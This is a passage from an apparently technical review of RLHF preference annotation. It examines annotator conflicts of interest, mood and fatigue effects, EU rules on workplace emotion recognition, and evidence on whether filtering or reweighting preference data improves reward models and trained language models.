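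The evidence from preference datasets is more mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined that dataset and two others, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Giving less weight to every label that favors agreement would therefore penalize many good answers.

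Excluding individual users wouldn't help much, since the people who remain would enjoy flattery too. A developer could instead show the same answers to people who did not ask the question. If users consistently rate answers that agree with them more highly than these outsiders do, the difference is an estimate of how much their stake affects their judgment. But outsiders may miss things that only the user knows, so the comparison works best for claims that someone can check.

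### Declarations, exclusion and removing the gain

Asking annotators to declare their interests makes most sense for products, because employment and share ownership are facts that people can report. Neither Liu, Cai and colleagues nor Treiman and colleagues asked participants to do so, so their experiments don't show how many annotators would answer honestly. That would depend largely on what happens to those who declare an interest. If they lose work, annotators with an interest will keep quiet. A developer could instead give annotators who declare one other comparisons at the same pay.

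Excluding people from comparisons that involve their own product is easy, since plenty of others can judge those pairs. But it's a bad idea to exclude them for their values, because someone who admits to wanting a model that respects their religion isn't necessarily more biased than someone who wants the same thing and doesn't mention it. Users also know best whether an answer solved their problem. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, which would let users judge that while someone else checks the facts.

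Developers can apply rules that remove the gain from misreporting without knowing who has a stake. Hiding product names makes it harder to favor a product, and limiting how many labels each person contributes on a topic makes exaggeration less effective. Assigning pairs at random also limits the developer's ability to steer the result. But these rules are aimed at people who set out to influence the model, and they don't correct the ratings of a flattered user, who is reporting a real preference.

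A developer could test whether hiding product names is enough by asking annotators about their conflicts of interest, then showing the names to a random half of them. If people favor their own company's product only when they can see the name, the developer can hide the names and keep everyone. If they favor it either way, they may recognize its style or just like that kind of answer. The developer can't tell which from the labels, so it is safer to have other people judge that product.

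## Does emotional state change judgments?

Annotators bring their moods to work, and the work can change how they feel. A morning of reading violent answers may leave an annotator upset, numb or just tired, which are different conditions. Mood is a general good or bad feeling that can last for hours and isn't about anything in particular. Arousal is how alert or worked up a person is, so it is high in both excitement and fear. Stress is the strain of facing demands that seem hard to cope with, and fatigue is reduced capacity after sustained effort. An annotator can be tired but cheerful, so a screen for one condition may miss another.

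Self-report is the cheapest way to measure emotional state. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, used Pick-A-Mood, a picture scale on which people choose one of nine moods. They grouped "excited" with "calm" as pleasant and "tense" with "bored" as unpleasant, a grouping that ignores arousal. They also used the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate how demanding a task was on six scales from 0 to 100.

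Developers can also monitor how annotators behave. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026), a dataset of people's emotional reactions to texts, tracked delays, hesitation, repeated labels and signs of growing fatigue. The researchers sent reminders to annotators whose behavior stood out and had labels redone when they confirmed a problem. But a slow answer can come from care as easily as from fatigue. Physiological measures such as heart rate and skin conductance mainly track arousal and can't show whether coffee or a disturbing answer caused it.

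### How distressing work could shift many labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain how distressing work could bias a reward model. Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels comes from annotators in an altered state, which raises their chance of choosing answer A by $\delta$. A's overall share then rises by $f\delta$. For example, if the state affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing A, the share rises by 3 points. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift, because the error is systematic.

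For two evenly matched answers, a 3-point shift creates a score gap of 0.12. Under the formula for the best language model $\pi^*$, this gap multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.12/\tau}$, which is 1.13 when $\tau = 1$ and about 3.3 when $\tau = 0.1$. Training amplifies genuine preferences in the same way, so the shift matters most when annotators would otherwise have little preference between the answers. If the shift instead cuts A's share from 80% to 77%, the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.21 and A stays well ahead.

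Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same disturbing material may also be in similar states at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey sampling to show how much information this costs. If $N$ annotators give one label each, work in groups of $n$, and have a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, the labels are worth only as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

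independent ones. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The correlation doesn't make the average shift any larger, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of A's share is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent labels and 7.2 points with 48, so a 3-point shift would be lost in the noise.

Checking agreement between annotators may not reveal the problem either. Suppose annotators choose A 90% of the time when rested and 50% of the time when exhausted, and half of all labels come from each state. If the annotators' states are independent, two annotators agree 58% of the time, the same rate as if everyone always chose A 70% of the time. If both annotators are always in the same state, agreement rises to 66%, so shared exhaustion makes the data look more reliable. *It's Up to Interpretation* reports experiments in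 which different emotional states led to different preferences, and standard agreement measures could not distinguish these differences from random noise. But the annotators were language models, so the experiments don't show that people's preferences change this way.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who report no data of their own, point out that public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from preference comparisons. Strain from moderation or safety labeling could carry over when the same people also do preference work, or strain could arise during preference work if the prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

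They predict that strained annotators will favor answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. This draws on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. The prediction leads to five tests.

| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Annotators favor validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content builds up | Developers' private records of who judged what, and when |
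| Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Outputs of public models |
| Models trained with different annotators and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Outputs of models with known differences in annotation |
| Affected models give more validation relative to advice when users are distressed | Outputs of models with known differences in annotation |
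| Affected models offer support more often, and refuse less, on borderline safety prompts | Outputs of models with known differences in annotation |

Only the first prediction directly concerns annotators. The second is weak evidence about their state, because rested annotators would also want a chatbot to be warmer toward a grieving user than toward someone asking about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their prediction with a model that is equally warm on every topic, but ordinary good judgment would not produce equal warmth either. They acknowledge that deliberate design and other differences in training could also explain what they find.

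Their planned pilot would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, taken from successive stages of training. GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. The pilot can therefore test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but not whether strained people caused that style.

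A developer with annotation records could test the hypothesis more directly. The researchers suggest checking whether an annotator's choices drift within a session, whether many annotators' choices change together, and whether the changes follow a rise in distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. To test whether stress causes the changes, they propose comparing annotators in neutral conditions with annotators under induced stress, which would need ethical review.

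### Mood and the quality of crowdsourced work

Qiu and colleagues recruited 600 workers on MTurk and asked about their mood before the task. Each worker did one of four tasks, using either an ordinary web page or one of two chatbots, with 50 people in each of the 12 combinations. About 74% reported a pleasant mood, 23% an unpleasant one and 3% a neutral one.

The study's headline result is that workers in pleasant moods produced work of over 20% higher quality. This is the best case, from a task that involved looking up a store's rating on Google Maps.

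| Interface for the store task | Accuracy in pleasant moods | Accuracy in unpleasant moods | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic, direct chatbot | 68.2% | 46.3% | 0.031 |
| Calm, considerate chatbot | 63.3% | 43.1% | 0.033 |

Qiu and colleagues report only these two significant differences in accuracy between moods. If they compared moods in all eight combinations of task and chatbot, neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Each combination had 50 people, of whom probably only about a dozen were in an unpleasant mood.

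The interface seems to have mattered at least as much as mood. On the web page, workers in unpleasant moods got 76.1% of store ratings right, more than workers in pleasant moods did with either chatbot. A developer who saw poor results from unhappy workers using a chatbot could have switched them to the web page instead of replacing them.

Even if the largest difference is real, a mood screen would achieve little. With the study's overall mix of moods, excluding everyone in an unpleasant mood would raise accuracy with the first chatbot from about 63% to 68%, but would remove nearly a quarter of the workers. The workers also chose when to take part and were not randomly assigned a mood, so something else, such as money trouble, could explain both an unpleasant mood and poor work.

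Qiu and colleagues build on a 2019 study in which Zhuang and Gadiraju surveyed workers about their mood and then tested its effects on information-finding tasks. Mood affected how engaged workers felt, through their sense of reward or accomplishment. The study did not find the same effect on performance, and engagement is a poor measure of accuracy. In one of Qiu and colleagues' conditions, workers in unpleasant moods completed more optional tasks than those in pleasant moods (10.8 versus 7.2).

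In three experiments, Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues (2013, *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms*) compared making workers happy with selecting workers who said they were happy. Workers did better creative work when the researchers induced happiness, but those who merely reported feeling happy did worse, so screening for happiness in these experiments would have selected workers who did worse.

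The result is evidence against using reported mood as a sign of quality, though it may not apply to judging chatbots. Producing a creative idea is different from choosing between two finished answers, and cheerfulness might help with only one of them. Finding a store's rating is also very different from preference annotation, because it has one right answer and doesn't require weighing tone against detail. Qiu and colleagues' closest task to preference annotation was deciding whether a store review was positive or negative, and they report no significant effect of mood on accuracy in that task. None of these studies trained a model on the workers' answers.

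Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, trained models using a system that assigned each item to an annotator based on the annotator's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Compared with ignoring mood and fatigue, the system reduced labeling errors and somewhat improved the models' accuracy. But the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua had programmed fatigue to worsen their performance by 2% or 4%. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can exploit such an effect if it exists, but not whether it exists in people. The tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and predicting who survived the *Titanic*, also had known answers.

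### What changes during a session

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels changed as annotators worked through a task. On Prolific, 908 people in the United States each labeled 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Beck and colleagues call these effects small, but many annotators label far more than 50 items.

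Fatigue, boredom, growing skill, or the influence of earlier tweets on how people saw later ones could explain the decline. The study can't separate these explanations because each tweet appeared in the same position for everyone who judged it.

The fixed order also makes the effect less certain. A few especially hateful tweets may have landed near the start by chance, and about 15 people would have seen each of them there. Yet the standard errors match what we would expect if all 44,550 labels were independent. If labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.4, the survey-sampling formula implies that the standard errors would be roughly 2.6 times as large. The effect on "offensive" would still be statistically significant, but the effect on "hateful" would not.

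This kind of decline may matter less for preference pairs. An annotator who grows more tolerant of rude language will probably judge both answers more leniently, and much of the change will cancel out. The change matters when only one answer is rude, because the annotator then has less reason to reject it. Random ordering prevents the same pairs from always coming last, but it doesn't remove the average shift toward leniency.

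### Are calm judgments better?

Screening annotators for calmness assumes, as Rawls did when he set aside judgments made when upset, that being upset makes judgments less reliable. That assumption is doubtful for harmful content, because distress can be an apt response to such content. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* describes hate speech labels as depending on annotators' emotional and moral reactions. It also cites research showing that offensive phrases seem weaker to people in their second language. Emotional distance may make a phrase seem milder without making the judgment more accurate.

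Excluding distressed annotators could therefore make a model more permissive. Suppose 100 people compare a polite reply with one that mocks disabled people. The mocking reply upsets 40 of them, and 36 of those choose the polite one. Among the other 60, only 24 choose it. The polite reply wins 60 to 40. If the developer excludes everyone who was upset, it loses 24 to 36, and the reward model would learn to score the mocking reply higher.

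Distress can also lead people to reject good answers. Someone who finds the subject of suicide painful might prefer an answer that avoids it, even when the other answer gives sound advice on getting help. The developer needs to know whether the annotator objects to the answer or to reading about the topic. A question about mood won't reveal that, but a written reason for the choice might.

A mood report taken after an answer may also reflect distress from earlier items. After twenty violent answers, an annotator might see a threat in a harmless one, or find a cruel one mild by comparison. To measure this effect, a developer could show the same pair of answers after either disturbing or neutral material, chosen at random, and compare the choices.

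Calmness is also a poor sign that an annotator is unaffected by the work. Someone who has read so much violent content that it no longer upsets them may report feeling fine and pass the screen. The decline in "hateful" and "offensive" labels is consistent with annotators becoming less sensitive, although the study didn't measure their feelings.

### The costs of monitoring emotions

Mood is private information, and the company asking about it often decides whether the annotator gets more work. As with conflicts of interest, people will hide their distress if they would lose work by admitting it, and the screen would then remove only the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues list the truthfulness of self-reported moods as a limitation, even though they did not exclude anyone for reporting a bad mood.

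Automatically monitoring annotators' emotions raises legal problems. Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, including virtual workspaces and hiring. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, body movements and typing patterns as examples of biometric data.

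For annotation, the rules have roughly these consequences.

| Method | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Asking annotators how they feel | Allowed, because no AI system infers the emotion |
| Detecting sadness from a webcam or voice | Banned |
| Detecting stress from typing patterns | Probably banned |
| Detecting fatigue | Allowed, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Inferring emotions from written justifications | Allowed, because text is not biometric data |
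| Detecting mood from biometric data | Unclear, because the rules do not distinguish mood from emotion |

A developer can't easily avoid the ban by calling stress detection a health measure. Under the guidelines, the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being, including stress and burnout, and the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health.

Methods outside the ban may still break data protection law. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices and stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position. About a year after the AI Act's bans took effect, regulators had not announced any enforcement of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

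Emotion detection may also be too unreliable to justify these drawbacks. The EU AI Act's *Recital 44* gives limited reliability as one reason for the ban, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. Cultural variation is a particular problem for annotation, which often draws on people in many countries. A system that mistakes one culture's ordinary expressions for distress would exclude people from that culture more often.

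### Breaks, rotation and limits on exposure

Developers can reduce strain without measuring anyone's emotions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure may improve both the data and the annotators' well-being. Qiu, Gadiraju and Zheng (2025), who studied crowdworkers' physical and mental health, also see a role for platforms and the companies that commission the work. No study has compared these measures with screening, but a paid five-minute break every hour takes up about 8% of working time, while excluding everyone in an unpleasant mood would have removed 23% of Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon's workers.

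Breaks could also help explain the changes that Beck and colleagues found. A developer could give a random half of annotators a break after 25 of 50 items and shuffle the items separately for each person. If the labels return to their starting level after the break, fatigue or boredom is the likely cause. If they don't, a break is unlikely to help, and the developer should look at how earlier items influence later ones.

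Limits on exposure target distress more directly than breaks do, but someone still has to judge the remaining disturbing material. Rotation spreads it among more people, and whether that reduces bias depends on how distress builds up. If the shift in a person's judgments is proportional to exposure, giving twice as many people half as much material doubles $f$ and halves $\delta$, so the total shift $f\delta$ stays the same. Rotation helps if judgments change only after heavy exposure. If a little exposure is enough, rotation makes the bias worse, because it also affects the ordinary comparisons that the extra people judge afterward. A small, well-supported team that judges only the disturbing material would then be better.

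## Does screened data produce better models?

Developers screen annotators in the hope that better labels will produce a better model. Researchers can test for improvement at four stages: how closely the labels agree with each other or with an expert's, how accurately a reward model trained on them predicts held-out choices, how well that reward model scores on a public benchmark, and how a language model trained with it behaves. The later tests cost more, so it matters whether a gain at one stage predicts a gain at the next.

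### How well each stage predicts the next

A large improvement in labels can produce only a small improvement in the reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, simulated an expert and a novice who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Adjusting the novice's weights raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%.

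More accurate reward models also don't consistently produce better language models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model with four reward models. People then compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Trained model won | Trained model lost |
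|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models produced better language models, but the gains weren't proportional. Ziya and Pythia differed by two points in accuracy, while the language models trained with them differed by 22 points in win rate. Beaver was less accurate than a coin flip, yet the model trained with it beat the dataset's answers twice as often as it lost to them, so those answers must have been easy to beat. Without a score for the language model before PPO, we can't tell how much Beaver helped or hurt.

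A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks the best of several answers better than it predicts the results of PPO training. In RewardBench 2, most questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a language model, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models with the same base model and matching training prompts raised its average to about 60, whether they had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Top-scoring reward models built from a different base model often failed to improve it. A screen that adds three points to a RewardBench 2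 score, as ranking by agreement did for ResponseRank, may therefore make no visible difference after PPO.

Benchmarks of personal taste did worse in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). Reward models' rankings on three such benchmarks correlated at 0.09 to 0.26 with their rankings by how well they chose among answers, and at 0.03 to 0.37 with their rankings after PPO. All these figures are multiples of 1/35, as we'd expect if the researchers ranked only six reward models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

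Accuracy and behavior can move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes models trained on extra labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. When the researchers randomized these labels, one version became slightly more accurate on held-out pairs, but its answers won less often.

### Experiments that clean the data and then train on it

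The main cleaning experiments all filter or weight items, and none removes annotators. They may drop a pair of answers because its label looks wrong, the answers are close or the prompt is poor, regardless of who judged it.

In an early example, Liu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data four times. They removed 5% of the 76,256 training pairs as toxic, ambiguous, repetitive or empty. On another 27%, GPT-4 preferred the answer that the human annotator had rejected, and they kept these pairs, evidently with GPT-4's label. Training with DPO on the cleaned data raised the average score of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from −10.1 to −9.4 and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from −9.3 to −9.0. But the cleaning mostly replaced human judgments with GPT-4's, and the scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model whose developers also used AI feedback, so the gain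 may show only that the trained models moved closer to what AI judges rate highly.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF pairs set aside for reward modeling, kept the pairs whose two answers it scored furthest apart, and trained a second reward model on those. They also trained reward models on random subsets of the same size, a control that most such studies lack. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final language model's answer to the one in the dataset, for the best subset of each kind.

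| Language model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Filtering beat random removal by 6 to 11 points. The researchers chose the best subset size after seeing the scores, which inflates the results for both methods. Mistral's score also rose by 4.5 points when they discarded 40% of the pairs at random, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Still, the filtered subsets scored higher at nearly every size, which is hard to attribute to chance or to the choice of subset size.

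The filter selects pairs by the size of the score gap, regardless of whether the label agrees with it, so it drops close calls and keeps mislabeled pairs with large gaps. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. The experiment is good evidence for dropping close pairs, but it provides little evidence about dropping annotators.

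The study by Lin and colleagues also shows the risk of ending an evaluation early. The filtered and random reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, so that test would have missed the gain. The models did differ in what the study calls calibrated accuracy, the average probability that a reward model gives to the chosen answer. This number can rise even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly. For example, a reward model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 59% if its scores for the two answers always differ by 1, and 68% if they always differ by 3.

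Yeh and Li (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*, testing 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best method had six public reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if more than half disagreed with its label. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and had a seventh reward model score its answers. The average score rose on all four datasets, from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback and from 6.51 to 6.83 on Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

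The other methods were much less dependable. Cleaning raised the average score in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. The second measure gives higher scores because it counts ties as successes, so two identical models that tie 30% of the time would each score 65%. On that measure, 45 of the 52 combinations scored above 50%, including one whose average score had fallen by half.

Removing the pairs that lost the vote worked better than reversing their labels. Reversal lowered the score on three of the four datasets. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, they found many greetings, vague questions and requests missing necessary information. Reversing a label doesn't fix such prompts. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' earlier suggestion that developers filter out small talk, and it means part of the benefit came from better prompts. The main comparisons had no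 control that removed the same number of pairs at random.

The best amount of data to remove is unclear. Yeh and Li put it at 20 to 30%, but when they varied the amount for two methods, removing 10% gave the best average score in four of eight comparisons.

### Flagged labels and learned weights

Min and colleagues searched for bad labels by asking which training pairs do the most harm. Their tool, an influence function, estimates how the loss on a small validation set would change if one training pair $d$ counted slightly more:

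$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the pair's loss, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high value means training on the pair moves the reward model away from the validation labels.

To look for a bias toward long answers, the researchers used a validation set in which people had preferred the shorter answer. Of the 100 HH-RLHF pairs with the highest values, people judged 47 to be mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties. Of 100 random pairs, they judged 13 to be mislabeled and 18 ties. The tool finds errors much more often than random sampling does, but a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose almost as many good labels as bad ones. The random sample suggests that HH-RLHF has far fewer outright errors than the 39% of samples that the automatic detector described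 earlier flagged as potentially noisy.

In a further test, Min and colleagues reversed 6.56% of the labels on 15,000 pairs to favor longer answers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs. To choose which labels to reverse back, they used influence values guided by validation pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. After they reversed 9.84% of the labels and retrained the model, its accuracy on those validation pairs rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, but its accuracy on validation pairs where people had preferred the longer answer fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%, so neither reward model did better than guessing overall.

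*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping a separate test set. The researchers learned a weight, $w_i$ in the ordinary reward-model loss, for each of 155,577 human preference pairs from the chatbot leaderboard Arena. Their method trains a reward model, calculates how its loss on a small set of trusted pairs would change with each weight, adjusts the weights and repeats. The trusted pairs covered science, mathematics and code, and qualified people or automatic checkers labelled them.

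The learned weights cut the loss of a half-billion-parameter reward model by 15% on unseen pairs from the same trusted source. In a related run, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these subjects. On average (using the geometric mean), it gave the better answer a probability of about 52%, and weighting raised this to 57%.

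In this experiment's main comparison, weighting all the pairs produced a lower loss (0.578) than the best exclusion method, which kept only the most useful pairs (0.619). The exclusion methods' losses rose sharply when they kept few pairs, possibly because the remaining data leaned toward long answers.

However, the weights don't measure annotator quality. One version calculates them only from the text of the prompt and answers, and it works nearly as well as a separate weight for every pair. Much of the gain may therefore come from picking out science questions from everyday chat. The method also uses thousands of trusted pairs that are not part of ordinary training. Driss and colleagues tested whether training on those pairs directly would be better, and got the lowest loss when they used 250 to set the weights and trained on the rest. They did not train a language model with the resulting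 reward models.

Developers can also keep the disagreement instead of cleaning it away. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on the share of votes for each answer. Each answer gets an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, and the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

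where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and $s$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so votes alone can't fix the scale, and the researchers added rough quality labels from other reward models or language model judges. They report better results than rival methods on four datasets with split votes, both for the reward models and after PPO. The extra labels may account for some of that.

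### What happens as more labels are wrong

Researchers can measure the damage from bad labels by reversing a known share of them. A reversed label does more harm than a random click, because half of random clicks are correct. A pool with 30% random clicks is equivalent to one with 15% reversed labels.

Moderate random error does limited harm. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that, below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

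Other studies from 2024 differ on the size of the loss. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30% cut DPO's win rate from 83.0% to 79.6%. In *ROPO* (2024), reversing 20% of labels reduced DPO's performance by as much as 14.4%. If a fifth of a pool's labels are random clicks, a perfect screen lowers the equivalent reversal rate by 10 points. On these figures, that might raise the win rate by anywhere from about 1.5 points to nearly 10, before subtracting the effect of losing good labels.

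A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can correct the loss instead of filtering the data. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a correction for a reversal rate $\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Suppose careful annotators prefer A 80% of the time, and 20% of labels get reversed. A's observed share is then 68%, which the formula in effect replaces with the correct value, $(0.68 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.40) = 0.80$. The division also magnifies chance fluctuations, so the corrected share needs about 2.8 times as many labels to be as precise as the raw one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reversal rate in most real annotation is between 5% and 20%.

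The correction fails if the errors are systematic. Suppose 20% of labels are still reversed overall, but all the reversals fall on the half of pairs where the better answer is shorter, so 40% of the labels on those pairs are wrong. If A's true share is 80%, its observed share on the affected pairs is 56%, which the formula raises only to 60%. On the unaffected pairs the observed share is already correct at 80%, but the formula raises it to 100%, which implies an infinite score gap.

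In experiments, another noise-tolerant loss, Dr. DPO, showed a similar weakness. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), randomly reversing 40% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2%, and Dr. DPO held up better. But *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that, in a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of labels were reversed to favor shorter answers.

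Filtering looks better than a corrected loss on real data. When Yeh and Li trained models on uncleaned data, those trained with the robust DPO loss scored below those trained with ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Ordinary DPO on the filtered data scored highest. A poor guess at the label-flip rate $\epsilon$ could explain robust DPO's low scores, but a developer with real annotators would also have to guess it.

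Larger models don't clearly benefit less from filtering. With the voting filter, Yeh and Li's 1-billion-parameter Llama gained an average of 1.01 points across the four datasets, and the 8-billion-parameter one gained 0.98. Driss and colleagues found that weights learned with their smallest reward model still helped one with 7 billion parameters, and that weighting helped at every dataset size they tried. None of these cleaning experiments trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what would happen at the scale of the leading models.

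### Why a filtered dataset can look better than it is

Besides changing the error rate, a filter makes the dataset smaller, usually makes the remaining comparisons easier, and can shift the mix of subjects, as it did when filtering by reward-model votes removed greetings and vague questions. Any of these changes could improve a model even if every discarded label was correct. The gains from RGPO, the weighting method, are hard to interpret for the same reason, because it also dropped ties.

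Test results can also overstate the benefit of screening if the developer screens the test annotators too. Suppose 70 of 100 test labels follow the majority view and 30 dissent. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 70%. If screening removes 20 of the dissenting labels, the same model gets 70 out of 80, or 88%.

Language model judges cause a subtler version of this problem. If annotators and the judge both favor long, confident answers, a screen that strengthens that bias will appear to work. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 examples and report significant agreement, but people who share the judge's bias would also agree with it.

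Three controls would deal with most of this:

- **Random removal.** When testing a screen for people, remove the same number of labels from the control by dropping random annotators, because one person's labels may cluster on particular topics.
- **Matched prompts.** Keep the same pairs in both datasets and change only whose label each pair carries.
- **Independent test labels.** Take them from people whom the screen did not select, or use questions with answers that someone can check.

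### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a reward model or a language model on human preference pairs screened for annotators' measured comprehension, time pressure, conflicts of interest or emotional state works better than training it on the unscreened pairs. ResponseRank used response times and Skywork tested better tools, but neither screened annotators.

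Driss and colleagues ran the closest test of screening votes by who cast them. They mixed human preferences with up to 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged votes could make the reward model worse, especially when they formed a large share of the data, but learned weights reversed the harm in almost every case. This supports excluding bots, but it is much weaker evidence for excluding people who were tired or misread an instruction, whose labels are mostly still informative.

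A dataset like MultiPref, with four judgments per pair, would allow a proper test of comprehension screening if the annotators had also taken a comprehension quiz. Researchers could select the pairs judged by at least one person who passed and one who failed, then train three reward models on them with one label per pair. The first model would use labels from people who passed, the second from people who failed, and the third from annotators chosen at random from everybody. Only the annotators would differ, since the pairs and the number of labels would be the same. For time pressure and fatigue, researchers could randomly assign people to a deadline or a break, so that the groups would not differ systematically in who was in them.

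The test set would have to be fairly large. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of test pairs, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy takes about 1,700 pairs, and a 1-point difference takes nearly 16,000 (for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result). The researchers would also need to train each reward model several times, since accuracy varies between runs. They would then have to train a language model with each reward model, because a clear difference between the reward models may disappear after PPO.
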